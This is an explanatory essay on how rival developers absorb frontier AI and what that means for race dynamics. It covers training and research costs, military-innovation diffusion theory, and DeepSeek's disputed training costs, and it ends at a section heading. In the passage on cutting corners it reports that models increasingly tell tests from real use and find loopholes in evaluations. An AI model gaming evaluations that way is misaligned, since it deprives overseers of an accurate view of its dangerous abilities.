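# How rivals absorb frontier AI and what that means for race dynamics

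## The race, the followers and the argument to be tested

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached at a given date. The developer with the most capable models is the leader. A follower, which may be a company or a state, reaches similar capability later, partly by learning from the leader. In late 2026 the leaders are American companies, and the best-known followers are Chinese companies that trail them by months. Many people in AI policy think this closeness is dangerous, because a developer with a rival just behind it has less room to be careful.

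That view joins two subjects that scholars usually study separately. One is diffusion, or how a technology passes from its inventor to rivals and what the rivals need before they can use it. The other is how competitors treat risk when each can see the other's progress. Both depend on what a frontier model is and where the money goes.

### How developers make a frontier model

Developers first collect and clean an immense amount of data, much of it text from the internet. In pretraining, they run the data through a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. A language model is trained at this stage to predict the next piece of text. When a prediction is wrong, the training software slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between units. Those strengths are the model's weights, or parameters. Anyone with the weights file and enough chips can run the model. Pretraining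 takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

The result has broad knowledge but needs post-training before it is a useful assistant. The part of post-training that matters most here is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and software rewards good attempts and penalizes bad ones. Sometimes the reward is based on human preferences. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer, so a developer can run huge numbers of attempts without a human judge.

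Developers have shifted their effort between these stages. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a million-fold increase in pretraining, and developers then turned to reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from post-training alone. The company has since fixed its pretraining problems and can pursue gains from both stages.

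All of this takes compute, meaning chips, data centers and electricity, but the final training run that produces a released model accounts for only a small part of research compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took about 23 percent of MiniMax's $141 million and about 12 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. The estimates have wide margins of error. Still, a leader spends most of its research compute budget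 on finding out what works, and a follower may be able to learn some of that without paying for it.

Spending continues after training because answering users also takes compute, a step called inference. Newer models use more of it because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A developer can spread the cost of training over all of a model's users, but it pays for inference with every use. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues against the idea that inference will stay a heavy burden, because the price of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly.

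### Who leads and who follows

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three companies competing at the very front: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. American developers have made every model at the frontier since 2023, as measured by the research group Epoch AI's index of test scores.

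The Chinese side is more crowded. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all have their own families of models. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a strong model in June 2026, LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul suggests that no single Chinese company may ever beat the American leaders on every measure, but that different ones may pass them on different measures, as ByteDance arguably has in video. The relevant rival for an American developer is therefore whichever of several dozen companies is closest.

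Most of these Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The American leaders mostly keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, in the year to July 2026. This split is a business choice and could change. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Alibaba leaning toward closed releases and Meta going back and forth between open and closed.

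States take part mostly as buyers and users. The publicly known frontier models come from companies, so a ministry or an army that wants one has to pay for access or download open weights. A government therefore depends on companies to benefit from its country's lead, and the two can come into conflict. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale lists the Pentagon among the risks to its business. Governments also influence the race from outside, most directly through rules on who may buy advanced chips.

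### Three things a rival may want

A rival may want to build a frontier model, to run one, or to turn one into economic or military power. People often call all three "catching up", but each requires different resources.

Building a model takes researchers, data, training chips and a long series of experiments before the final run. A rival that can build one can also build the next, without relying on anyone else to release it.

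Running a model takes much less than building one: the weights, or permission to use someone else's service, and chips for inference. Those chips can still be an obstacle. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI posted the weights of its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire explains that K3 is too large for a laptop or desktop and has to run on sophisticated AI chips, almost all of which American firms make. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to use K3 on its own service, more than some versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models cost. A government that downloads K3 avoids the entire cost of building it but still has to pay to run it.

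A country that has acquired a model must still turn it into power. The model adds to economic output only when factories, hospitals and offices reorganize their work around it, and to military strength only when armed forces do the same. A general staff that had the weights of an excellent model but nobody with clearance to connect it to the supply records would gain nothing from it.

A follower can trail in building AI and still do well at this last step. Wu (2026), in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, argues that China is aiming for models cheap enough and good enough for mass adoption rather than challenging American control of the frontier. Gul similarly describes American companies as making bold attempts at artificial general intelligence and Chinese companies as more concerned with practical uses. If so, the two sides may not be running the same race, a possibility Epoch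 AI also raises. But the same essay points to signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan of a stronger push toward general intelligence, so the contrast may not last.

### What cutting corners means

Safety effort is the time, compute and staff that a developer spends on testing, alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), security and monitoring instead of on faster progress. The companies themselves say the stakes are high. Nolan quotes Anthropic as telling investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

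Testing is the easiest part to shorten. Suppose a developer has planned six weeks of it and hears that a rival will launch in three. It can run the automatic tests, which take days, and drop the slow work, such as having biologists probe whether the model would help a novice make a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out such help. Models have also become more likely to tell a test from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. Hurried testing is more likely to miss this behaviour, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release.

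Securing the weights also slows a developer down, though less visibly. A careful developer limits which employees and machines can access them, so its researchers have to wait for approvals. A developer in a hurry might give hundreds of people direct access so that experiments run sooner. Anyone who steals the weights has a finished frontier model and needs only chips to run it. Good security therefore protects a developer's lead as well as the public, so caution is partly in the developer's own interest.

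Monitoring means watching what users and the developer's own AI agents do with a model. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own model, an episode Denain and Wu cite. A developer can catch such a campaign, or a criminal's attempt to write malware, only if it pays for monitoring systems and staff. It can save money by checking a small sample of conversations, or by launching a new product before its monitoring is ready.

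Earlier release brings all of these together, and it matters most for open weights. A company that serves a model from its own computers can patch it or switch it off. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, and users can strip out the safeguards fairly easily. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and posted the weights on July 27, so it had eleven days in which it could still have decided not to release them. A developer cuts a corner when it drops work that it would have done without a close rival. A fast release doesn't prove that this happened, since the developer may have finished its checks early.

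### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that close followers make AI more dangerous runs as follows.

1. Rivals can match the leader for much less than the leader spent.
2. So leads are short.
3. A short lead makes caution costly.
4. So close following lowers safety.

The reasoning behind premise 1 starts with Denain and Wu's point that if most research spending goes on exploratory experiments, a competitor who learns what works could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. The competitor might learn from publications and rumors, study how the leader's model behaves, or train on the leader's outputs (distillation). Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. However, "match" can mean any of the three aims above, and the premise is a much stronger claim about building than about running.

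Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives a version of premise 2 with a timeframe: any capabilities that appear at the frontier are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

Premise 3 follows if a developer's income and influence depend on being ahead. Epoch AI reasons in the same review that a company with so small a lead can hardly keep a market advantage by standing still, so it has to keep building better models or compete on other services. Anthropic's share-sale filing illustrates this pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as showing that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and declines to slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

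The step to premise 4 assumes that developers become less cautious when caution puts them at a disadvantage, but a company may accept the disadvantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the pace of development "can create pressure to prioritise speed over risk management". The premise also doesn't specify whose safety falls. The leader may test less because a follower is near, the follower may test less to get closer, or both may do so.

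An opposing argument accepts premises 1 and 2 but draws the opposite conclusion. If rivals will soon copy a lead, winning is worth less and there is less reason to rush. McGuire comes close to this argument in the Council on Foreign Relations interview when he worries that American companies "won't be able to justify spending many billions" on frontier models that Chinese companies can copy for free. McGuire means this as a warning about lost investment, but someone more afraid of haste could welcome the same prediction.

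An example with invented figures shows how the two lines of thought differ. Suppose a leader earns *v* for each month it is alone in front, its nearest rival is *g* months behind, and extra testing would delay release by *d* months. The lead is worth *g* × *v*, and the delay costs *d* × *v* as long as *d* is smaller than *g*. Let *v* be $1 billion and *d* two months. With a rival 24 months behind, the leader gives up $2 billion out of $24 billion. With a rival three months behind, it gives up $2 billion out of $3 billion, and a delay of more than three months would put the rival in front. Premise 3 emphasizes that caution now takes two-thirds of the prize, while the opposing thought is that the prize itself has shrunk from $24 billion to $3 billion, which gives the leader less reason to take large risks.

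The calculation holds only if being first brings no benefit that outlasts the lead, which may not be true. A company with the best models and the most chips can use them to speed up its own research, and Epoch AI expects this advantage to grow within a few years. If a three-month lead can become permanent, being first is worth far more than *g* × *v*, even when the follower is close.

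## What military history says about who adopts an innovation

How long a lead lasts depends on what rivals need to adopt the leader's invention. Political scientists have studied this for warships, aircraft and bombs, and one influential answer is adoption-capacity theory. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that a state needs both the money to buy or build a new technology and an organization that can change its recruiting, training and operations to use it. Many states have only one of these. So a rival that can afford a frontier model, or copy one cheaply, may still fail to gain power from it.

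The theory covers what Horowitz calls major military innovations: large changes in how leading armed forces fight that let them get more power out of what they have. A new machine alone doesn't qualify. Horowitz (2018) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-19th century. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to project power quickly, and other armies then reorganized to do the same. The time followers take to adopt an innovation is counted from the "demonstration point", when a pioneer's action first makes the innovation's full potential reasonably clear to everyone else. For nuclear weapons, that was the bombing of Hiroshima.

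### How Horowitz measures money and organization

Financial intensity is the amount of resources a state must mobilize to attempt an innovation. Horowitz measures it mainly by the cost of each unit of hardware, such as one ship or one bomb. He also asks whether the technology has civilian uses, because commercial buyers then share the cost. Dense railway networks were built largely because merchants wanted fast shipping, and armies used the same lines to move troops. Stealth aircraft have no civilian customers, so a state that wants them has to pay the full cost.

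Organizational capital is harder to measure. *Book Review*, an essay on the 2010 book in the Yale Review of International Studies, quotes Horowitz's description of it as "a virtual stockpile of change assets" that armed forces need when the character of war changes. It consists of doctrine, education and training, the parts of fighting power that aren't technology. One can estimate a company's organizational capital by subtracting the value of its physical assets from the value of its stock. Armies have no share price, so Horowitz uses three indirect measures.

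One factor is critical task focus, meaning how broadly an organization defines its job. Horowitz judges this from internal documents and finds, for example, that the US Marines define their objectives more broadly than the US Army does. Organizations get into trouble when they confuse the job with a particular way of doing it. Horowitz (2010), in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, gives the example of the US Army in Vietnam, which had come to treat overwhelming firepower as an end in itself. It measured success in body counts and found counterinsurgency hard to learn.

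Experimentation is the share of resources an organization puts into trying out disruptive ideas, which Horowitz measures from budgets. Organizational age is the number of years since the state last changed regime or lost a major war, and a high age means low organizational capital. Old organizations accumulate layers of command and people whose status depends on existing methods, and any of them may be able to block a change. Losing a major war forces an army to rebuild, so Horowitz resets its age to zero.

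Horowitz infers how much organizational capital an innovation requires from how much the first adopter had. A state should succeed if it has more money and organizational capital than the innovation requires. This method can set the requirement too high, because the first adopter may have had far more organizational capital than it needed.

### What the combinations predict

High expense and the need to reorganize both slow an innovation's spread, but they favour different states. Expensive innovations reinforce the existing order because the leading powers can afford them. Innovations that demand a large reorganization are often harder for those powers to adopt, because they have the most invested in the old way of fighting, and this gives smaller, more adaptable states a chance. Horowitz thinks this makes conflict more likely. Heavy organizational demands also prolong the pioneer's advantage,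 because a rival with enough money can order ships immediately but needs much longer to develop officers who know how to use them.

Combining these rules gives four possibilities.

| Money needed | Organizational change needed | Speed of spread | Pioneer's advantage | Who gains | Horowitz's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Slowest | Longest | Rich powers that can also reorganize | Aircraft carriers |
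| High | Low | Slow, then faster as costs fall | Shorter, until rivals find the money | Rich powers | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Fast among flexible organizations, slow among established ones | Long against established organizations | Young and nimble organizations | Suicide terrorism |
| Low | Low | Fastest | Shortest | Almost anyone, at the expense of established powers | None |

Horowitz's remaining case, the battle fleet of the early 20th century, rates medium on both. None of the four cases falls in the bottom row, so the theory is untested where copying should be easiest. This matters for AI because downloading a model that somebody else has paid for seems, at first sight, to belong in that row.

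### What a state can do if it cannot adopt

A state that lacks the money or organization to adopt an innovation, or decides it isn't worth the trouble, can instead counter the innovation, form an alliance or become neutral.

Countering an innovation is often much cheaper than adopting it. According to Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz finds that most countries would far rather answer aircraft carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles than acquire carriers. Prices explain this preference. In Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, the interviewer puts a long-range anti-ship missile at between a couple of hundred thousand dollars and a little over a million, and the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford at more than $13 billion. Mauro Gilli, one of the two political scientists interviewed, accepts the point but notes that leading states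 can also impose costs on their rivals. The American B-1 bomber forced the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defences. China, despite its missiles, has also built carriers.

A state can ally with the innovator (bandwagoning) or with others against it (balancing). The weaker state in an alliance gives up some freedom of action, though its ally may also share technology and know-how. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons chose American protection instead. South Korea, for example, abandoned its nuclear programme after the United States had extended its guarantee. A state can also remain neutral and stay out of the contest.

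These options let a state protect itself from a rival's innovation without matching it, so a wide capability gap doesn't by itself leave the state helpless.

### The four cases

Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world with battleships and saw the carrier's planes mainly as spotters for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could strike on its own. They gained a lasting advantage over Britain by reorganizing around the carrier.

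Few navies could use a carrier well even after everyone knew the right way to do it. A navy has to run the ship, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate with the rest of the fleet at the same time. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. When Horowitz wrote in 2018, China had been working on it for two decades and was only beginning to be competent. By the 2010 book's standard, the United States is the only country that has fully adopted carrier warfare since the Second World War, which would make this the longest-lasting advantage of the four. But *Book Review* argues that this standard is too strict, since it seems to require a supercarrier with a full escort group, and that France's smaller Charles de Gaulle is also a success. By a looser standard, the United States would still have a long lead but not a monopoly.

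Nuclear weapons required enormous sums but comparatively little military reorganization, and even a crude bomb gives its owner great power. The American monopoly lasted only four years, from 1945 to the first Soviet test in 1949, and Soviet spies helped to shorten it. Britain gained access to nuclear know-how through its alliance with the United States. Yet more than eighty years later, only nine states have the weapons. A pioneer can therefore lose its lead over its nearest rival within a few years while most countries still lack the technology decades later.

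Horowitz expects the cost of a bomb to fall as information and experienced scientists spread, and a state can also build up a programme gradually. That would explain late, poor adopters such as North Korea. *Book Review* offers a simpler explanation: a state that wants the bomb badly enough will get it. The nuclear record fits both accounts, so it can't show how much of the pattern comes from capacity and how much from fear. Horowitz's theory deliberately leaves out why states want an innovation.

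HMS Dreadnought, which entered service in 1906, was the first battleship to carry only big guns as its main armament. It outclassed every other battleship afloat, including Britain's own, and so wiped out much of the value of Britain's existing lead. Newer naval powers were worse off at first. But Germany had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon, and according to Chavez, Horowitz argues that the break with older designs eventually helped it gain on Britain. Germany had its first comparable ship in service within three years.

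Suicide terrorism is nearly the reverse of the nuclear case. The materials for an attack cost about $150 by one widely cited estimate, so any group can afford them. But the organizational demands are severe, because a group has to change how it recruits and trains, and accept the loss of its own members. Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite group, began its suicide attacks in November 1982, the year it was founded. The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, also a young group, carried out 191 attacks by 2003. Among the leading older groups, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted the tactic, and the Palestine Liberation Organization did so only after 2000.

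Al Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members in the 1990s and still sent people to Hezbollah to learn suicide bombing. Members of Hamas apparently trained with Hezbollah after Israel deported them to Lebanon in 1992, a decade after the first such attack. So the knowledge took years to spread even though the hardware was simple. However, the idea of a pioneer's advantage makes little sense here, since these groups mostly fight governments rather than each other.

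### Is an old organization a rigid one?

The argument in each of the three cases about states rests on the history of a handful of countries. There are enough terrorist groups for statistical analysis, which makes the terrorism case the most open to criticism.

Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors* article draws on a database of 823 groups covering 1968 to 2006 and analyzes the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Suicide attacks had been used by 41 of them. In the simplest model, each additional year of organizational age lowers the odds of adopting suicide attacks by about 6 percent. In a fuller model, a religiously motivated group has a 50 to 60 percent chance of adopting in its first five years, 27 percent by year 15 and 15 percent by year 22. For other groups, the chance is at most 7.5 percent in the first five years, and age makes no significant difference.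 Horowitz argues that religious networks spread the know-how between groups, so a flexible group outside them has nobody to learn from.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli criticized this analysis in *The spread of military innovations* (2014). Horowitz replied, and they answered in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). One of their objections is that Horowitz computes a group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, even if the group collapsed long before. Two groups that each lasted a single year, one founded in 2005 and the other in 1983, would therefore have ages of 1 and 23. The simplest model then gives the first a 38 percent chance of adoption and the second a 13 percent chance, although neither existed long enough to develop a bureaucracy.

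The measure therefore records when a group was founded, so it also reflects everything else that changed over those years. Eighteen of the 41 adopters appeared after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when militants around the world already knew about the tactic. Some of these groups may have formed to use it.

The Gillis prefer size to age as a measure of rigidity. Horowitz borrows the idea of disruptive innovation from the business scholar Clayton Christensen, whose work is about the troubles of large firms and includes examples of old firms that coped and young ones that didn't. The Gillis therefore sorted the groups into four bands, from under 100 members to over 10,000. If rigidity were the obstacle, larger groups should adopt less, but size had either no significant effect on adoption or a positive one.

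They also object that Horowitz assumes every group wanted to adopt, and so treats every group that didn't as unable to. To measure the incentive to adopt, they added the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army each group faced. Groups facing more mechanized armies were more likely to adopt. With this measure included, the effect of a group's age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models.

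The Gillis quote and summarize a reply from Horowitz, who argues that they tested the wrong theory. He says adoption-capacity theory owes more to Rebecca Henderson's research on radical innovation among makers of photolithography equipment than to Christensen, so it gives no reason to expect size to matter. In his account, the important factor is whether a group already existed when the innovation appeared, and the core prediction is that groups founded before 1981 should adopt less often than later ones. Horowitz also finds the size bands too coarse, because the band from 100 to 1,000 members covers a tenfold difference, and he doubts that armoured vehicles have much to do with attacks on police stations and other fixed targets.

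The Gillis' statistical argument is stronger than Horowitz's. Comparing groups founded before and after 1981 can't separate flexibility from exposure to other groups' suicide campaigns, because a group founded in 1987 lived through years of those campaigns and one that dissolved in 1987 did not. Henderson's research treats size as an obstacle too, and Horowitz suggests in a footnote that data on size, if anyone could collect it, might show that larger groups adopt less. When he reran his analysis with size included, the results resembled the Gillis'. Their alternative is also rough, and they concede that vehicle counts are an imperfect measure of how hard a target is to hit.

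This undermines one measure in one case. The Gillis say they think organizations matter for the spread of military innovations in general, and in other work they found organizational obstacles to drone warfare. The reviewer in *Book Review* has a broader worry that old organizations may have survived because they adapt well, and that if nobody can define organizational capital tightly, it is tempting to conclude that a state had it because it succeeded. Anyone who predicts that a particular army or ministry will fail to absorb AI faces the same problem, and needs evidence about its flexibility that doesn't come from the outcome.

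### Why stolen designs may not be enough

Adoption-capacity theory concerns who can bear the cost of an innovation. It takes that cost as given, so it does not address whether a copy costs less than the original. Many scholars have assumed that it does, because a latecomer saves money and time by using research that the leader has paid for. They call this the "advantage of backwardness." In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue that latecomers no longer have this advantage with advanced weapons, because the weapons have become so much more complex.

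"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" compares two rising powers. Imperial Germany set out to match the Dreadnought and built a comparable battleship. China set out to match American stealth fighters with its J-20 and had not succeeded when the article was published. China should have had the easier task, because it had huge foreign investment, gained access to foreign technology through trade on an unprecedented scale, and ran an extensive campaign of industrial and cyber espionage.

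In the interview with Gady, the brothers say that stolen files may be outdated or incomplete, and often don't explain how to produce a special material or fit the parts together. Much of the know-how is tacit, learned from experience and never written down. It is scattered across thousands of engineers and workers, so kidnapping one key engineer no longer helps. Small errors, such as an impurity in a turbine blade or a slightly wrong cooling hole, can destroy an engine, and a perfect component can corrode faster because of the metal in the part next to it. In The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis note that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with only one engine.

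The Gilli brothers' favourite evidence is the jet engine. China had worked on the type its fighters need since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in the decade before the interview, but its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. When political scientists object that a determined state will find a way, Mauro Gilli answers that determination can't replace experience, which takes a long time to build. However, two cases a century apart are weak support for a general law, and the Chinese case was unfinished in 2019. That case showed that imitation was slow and expensive, and the Gillis allow that some countries may catch up with time and effort.

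The Gillis' argument weakens the claim that rivals in AI can match a leader for much less than the leader spent, but it applies less well to copying an existing model. A rival with a copy of the weights already has the finished product, while an engineer with a blueprint still has to build the engine. A copied model is also useful even if it falls slightly short of the original, whereas an engine with the same shortfall may kill the pilot. The argument applies better to building the next model, which draws on the experience of research teams, and to making the advanced chips that models run on.

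### From warships to AI

In the 2018 article, Horowitz classes AI as an enabling technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile. It can steer a vehicle, sort through drone footage or help a commander manage a battle. It is therefore not a military innovation in itself, and Horowitz thought that no armed force had yet used it in a way that counted as one. Adoption-capacity theory deals with mature innovations, so he had to adapt it to AI.

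He also limited the article to narrow AI, meaning systems that do one specific task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. He expected these to matter most to armed forces over the following two decades. A single frontier model can now write software, read images and draft plans, so only some of his reasoning applies to today's models.

On the financial side, Horowitz mainly argues that companies will pay for AI because they want it for shopping, farming and trading shares. When commercial demand drives a technology, firms in many countries copy it, and governments can draw on those firms. He noted that developers were also giving away a good deal of their work, as Google did with its TensorFlow software in 2015. If military uses grow out of this commercial work, a pioneer's advantage should be short-lived, and the competition should involve many countries and companies, more like the contest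 over steel and chemicals in the late 19th century than the race to the moon. The argument also applies to general models, which have even more civilian customers than narrow ones.

Computing costs, however, could limit who adopts AI. Training an advanced system takes expensive hardware, and Horowitz warned that if only the richest companies and countries could afford it, AI would help the rich get richer. But he assumed that running a trained system takes far less computing power than training it, and that the system spreads easily as software. Those assumptions fit the narrow systems of 2018 better than they fit a model as demanding to run as Kimi K3.

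Besides the commercial scenario, Horowitz considered one in which the most important military systems have no civilian counterpart. Software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed might be an example. Rivals would have to steal such systems or develop them themselves, so the pioneer's advantage would last longer. This scenario is quite plausible for narrow AI, because a program that tags photographs can't run a battle. It is less plausible for general models, because a logistics company and a general staff might use the same one. Armed forces would still have to protect that model against hacking and deception to a standard that few businesses need.

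Organizational demands slow adoption in both scenarios. Horowitz expected little resistance to tools that help people do their existing jobs, such as Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video automatically, which threatened nobody's status. He expected more resistance to replacing a few expensive crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones, because that changes which careers lead to the top. Armed forces would need new specialties and would have to promote people who understand both operations and algorithms. Horowitz saw a warning in the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from a carrier and land on it autonomously. The navy spent the money on a refuelling drone that supports crewed jets. He feared that the United States might repeat the Royal Navy's experience with the carrier, inventing the technology and then losing to someone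 who used it better.

This part of the theory probably applies to general AI as well as narrow AI, although a model that can do many jobs might disrupt more careers at once, or might need fewer specialists to operate it. Horowitz's article doesn't provide enough evidence to determine which is more likely.

Horowitz expects states to feel pressure to race whether AI spreads slowly or quickly. If it spreads slowly, governments fear that a rival will gain an advantage they can't quickly copy. If it spreads quickly, they feel they have to race just to keep up. A rival's progress in AI is also harder to see than an aircraft carrier under construction, which satellites can watch, so each side tends to assume the worst. If he is right, the fear of falling behind is missing from the opposing argument about close followers, that easy copying calms the race by making winning less valuable.

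Horowitz set artificial general intelligence aside as beyond the article's scope, but commented that developing it first would be decisive only if the winner could lock in its economic or military lead before others caught up. He thought that unlikely, because he doubted that general intelligence would arrive as a single distinct event or that any country would be far enough ahead when it arrived.

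## What it costs to lead, to follow and to run a model

Horowitz measures financial intensity mainly by the price of one unit of hardware, which works well for battleships because ten cost roughly ten times as much as one. The measure works poorly for a frontier model because a second copy of the weights costs almost nothing. The money goes into producing the first copy and into the machines that run all the copies.

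People who argue over whether AI is expensive often have different costs in mind. A developer pays for the final training run, which produces the model it releases, and for the research behind that run, including failed trials. Both require computing capacity, which the developer has to own or rent. Once the model exists, somebody has to pay a small amount to run it for every question it answers. These costs range from a fraction of a cent to hundreds of billions of dollars, so anyone who confuses them can badly misjudge how close a rival is.

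### Final runs and the research behind them

OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai all spend most of their research compute budgets on something other than final runs, as Denain and Wu found. The two Chinese companies had disclosed only their total spending on research compute, so Denain and Wu had to estimate what the final runs cost. They started from the number of arithmetic operations in each run and used this formula:

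cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time writing out attempts. They assumed a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00.

These assumptions greatly affect the estimated cost. Consider a hypothetical run of 10^24 operations on Nvidia's H800 chip, whose peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 25 percent utilization, the run takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. The same run costs $1.2 million under the most favourable assumptions and $5.6 million under the least favourable. To account for this range, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. They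 also matched each period's spending to models released a quarter later, because a company pays for a model months before releasing it.

For every dollar they spent on final training runs, OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other research, Z.ai $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. A follower that learns from the leader which ideas work should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's spending fits that prediction, but Z.ai's barely does.

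MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's research compute spending that went to final runs falls from about 23 percent to about 12 percent, the same as Z.ai's. The 12 percent is a lower bound, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but not the research behind them. Estimates this uncertain, from only three companies, are not enough to conclude that followers skip the experiments.

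The absolute amounts differ far more than the shares. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute in 2024, excluding final training runs. Over roughly the following year, Z.ai spent about $190 million and MiniMax about $110 million. Both built fewer and weaker models, so copying doesn't explain the whole difference. But a company can evidently remain a follower with a few percent of the leader's research budget.

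Research costs include salaries as well as compute. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, with $4.1 billion for training and research compute and $2.7 billion for inference, which leaves about $2.9 billion for salaries and everything else. Followers save on salaries too. According to Epoch AI, a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

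### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known figure for the cost of following comes from DeepSeek. In December 2024 the company released its V3 model and put the training cost at $5.576 million. A month later its reasoning model R1 became famous, investors sold American technology shares, and many people repeated the V3 figure as the price of matching American AI.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips for about eight weeks, or just under 2.8 million chip-hours, and calculated the figure by multiplying those hours by an assumed rent of $2 each, according to heise online's *DeepSeek*. The figure is therefore an estimate of what the final run would have cost a company that rented its chips.

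Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes DeepSeek's own statement that its cost figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In ablation experiments, researchers remove or change one part of a design to see how much it contributes. The figure also omits salaries. V3 learned some of its reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 models, which the company had to develop separately.

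Critics answered with much larger numbers. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800 chips and 10,000 of the faster-connected H100s, that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion, and that running them cost another $944 million. This is an estimate of capacity, so it can't replace the $5.6 million figure either. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from, and the two used them for trading, serving customers and research, so only part of the cost belongs to V3.

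A fairer figure lies in between. As an illustration, if final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek's research and final run together would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. That is four to eleven times the famous number, but at most about 1% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

V3 was also cheap compared with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from earlier in 2024. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, to train on about the same amount of text. At the same $2 an hour, Meta's run would have cost about $62 million, compared with $5.6 million for V3, and neither figure includes research. DeepSeek had found a more efficient way to train. However, the Interconnects essay estimates that only three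 to five other laboratories had managed this kind of optimization well, so a rival with $5.6 million and ordinary engineers could not have done the same.

In 2025, DeepSeek disclosed that training R1 had cost $294,000. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* cites this alongside a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training its foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. The two figures are not comparable, because DeepSeek made R1 by training an existing model, V3, further. The $294,000 covers only that last stage, while Altman was talking about whole models.

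The DeepSeek dispute therefore weakens, but does not refute, the claim that rivals can match a leader for much less than the leader spent. A skilled follower that already has the researchers and chips can build a strong model for tens of millions of dollars.

### Owning or renting the machines

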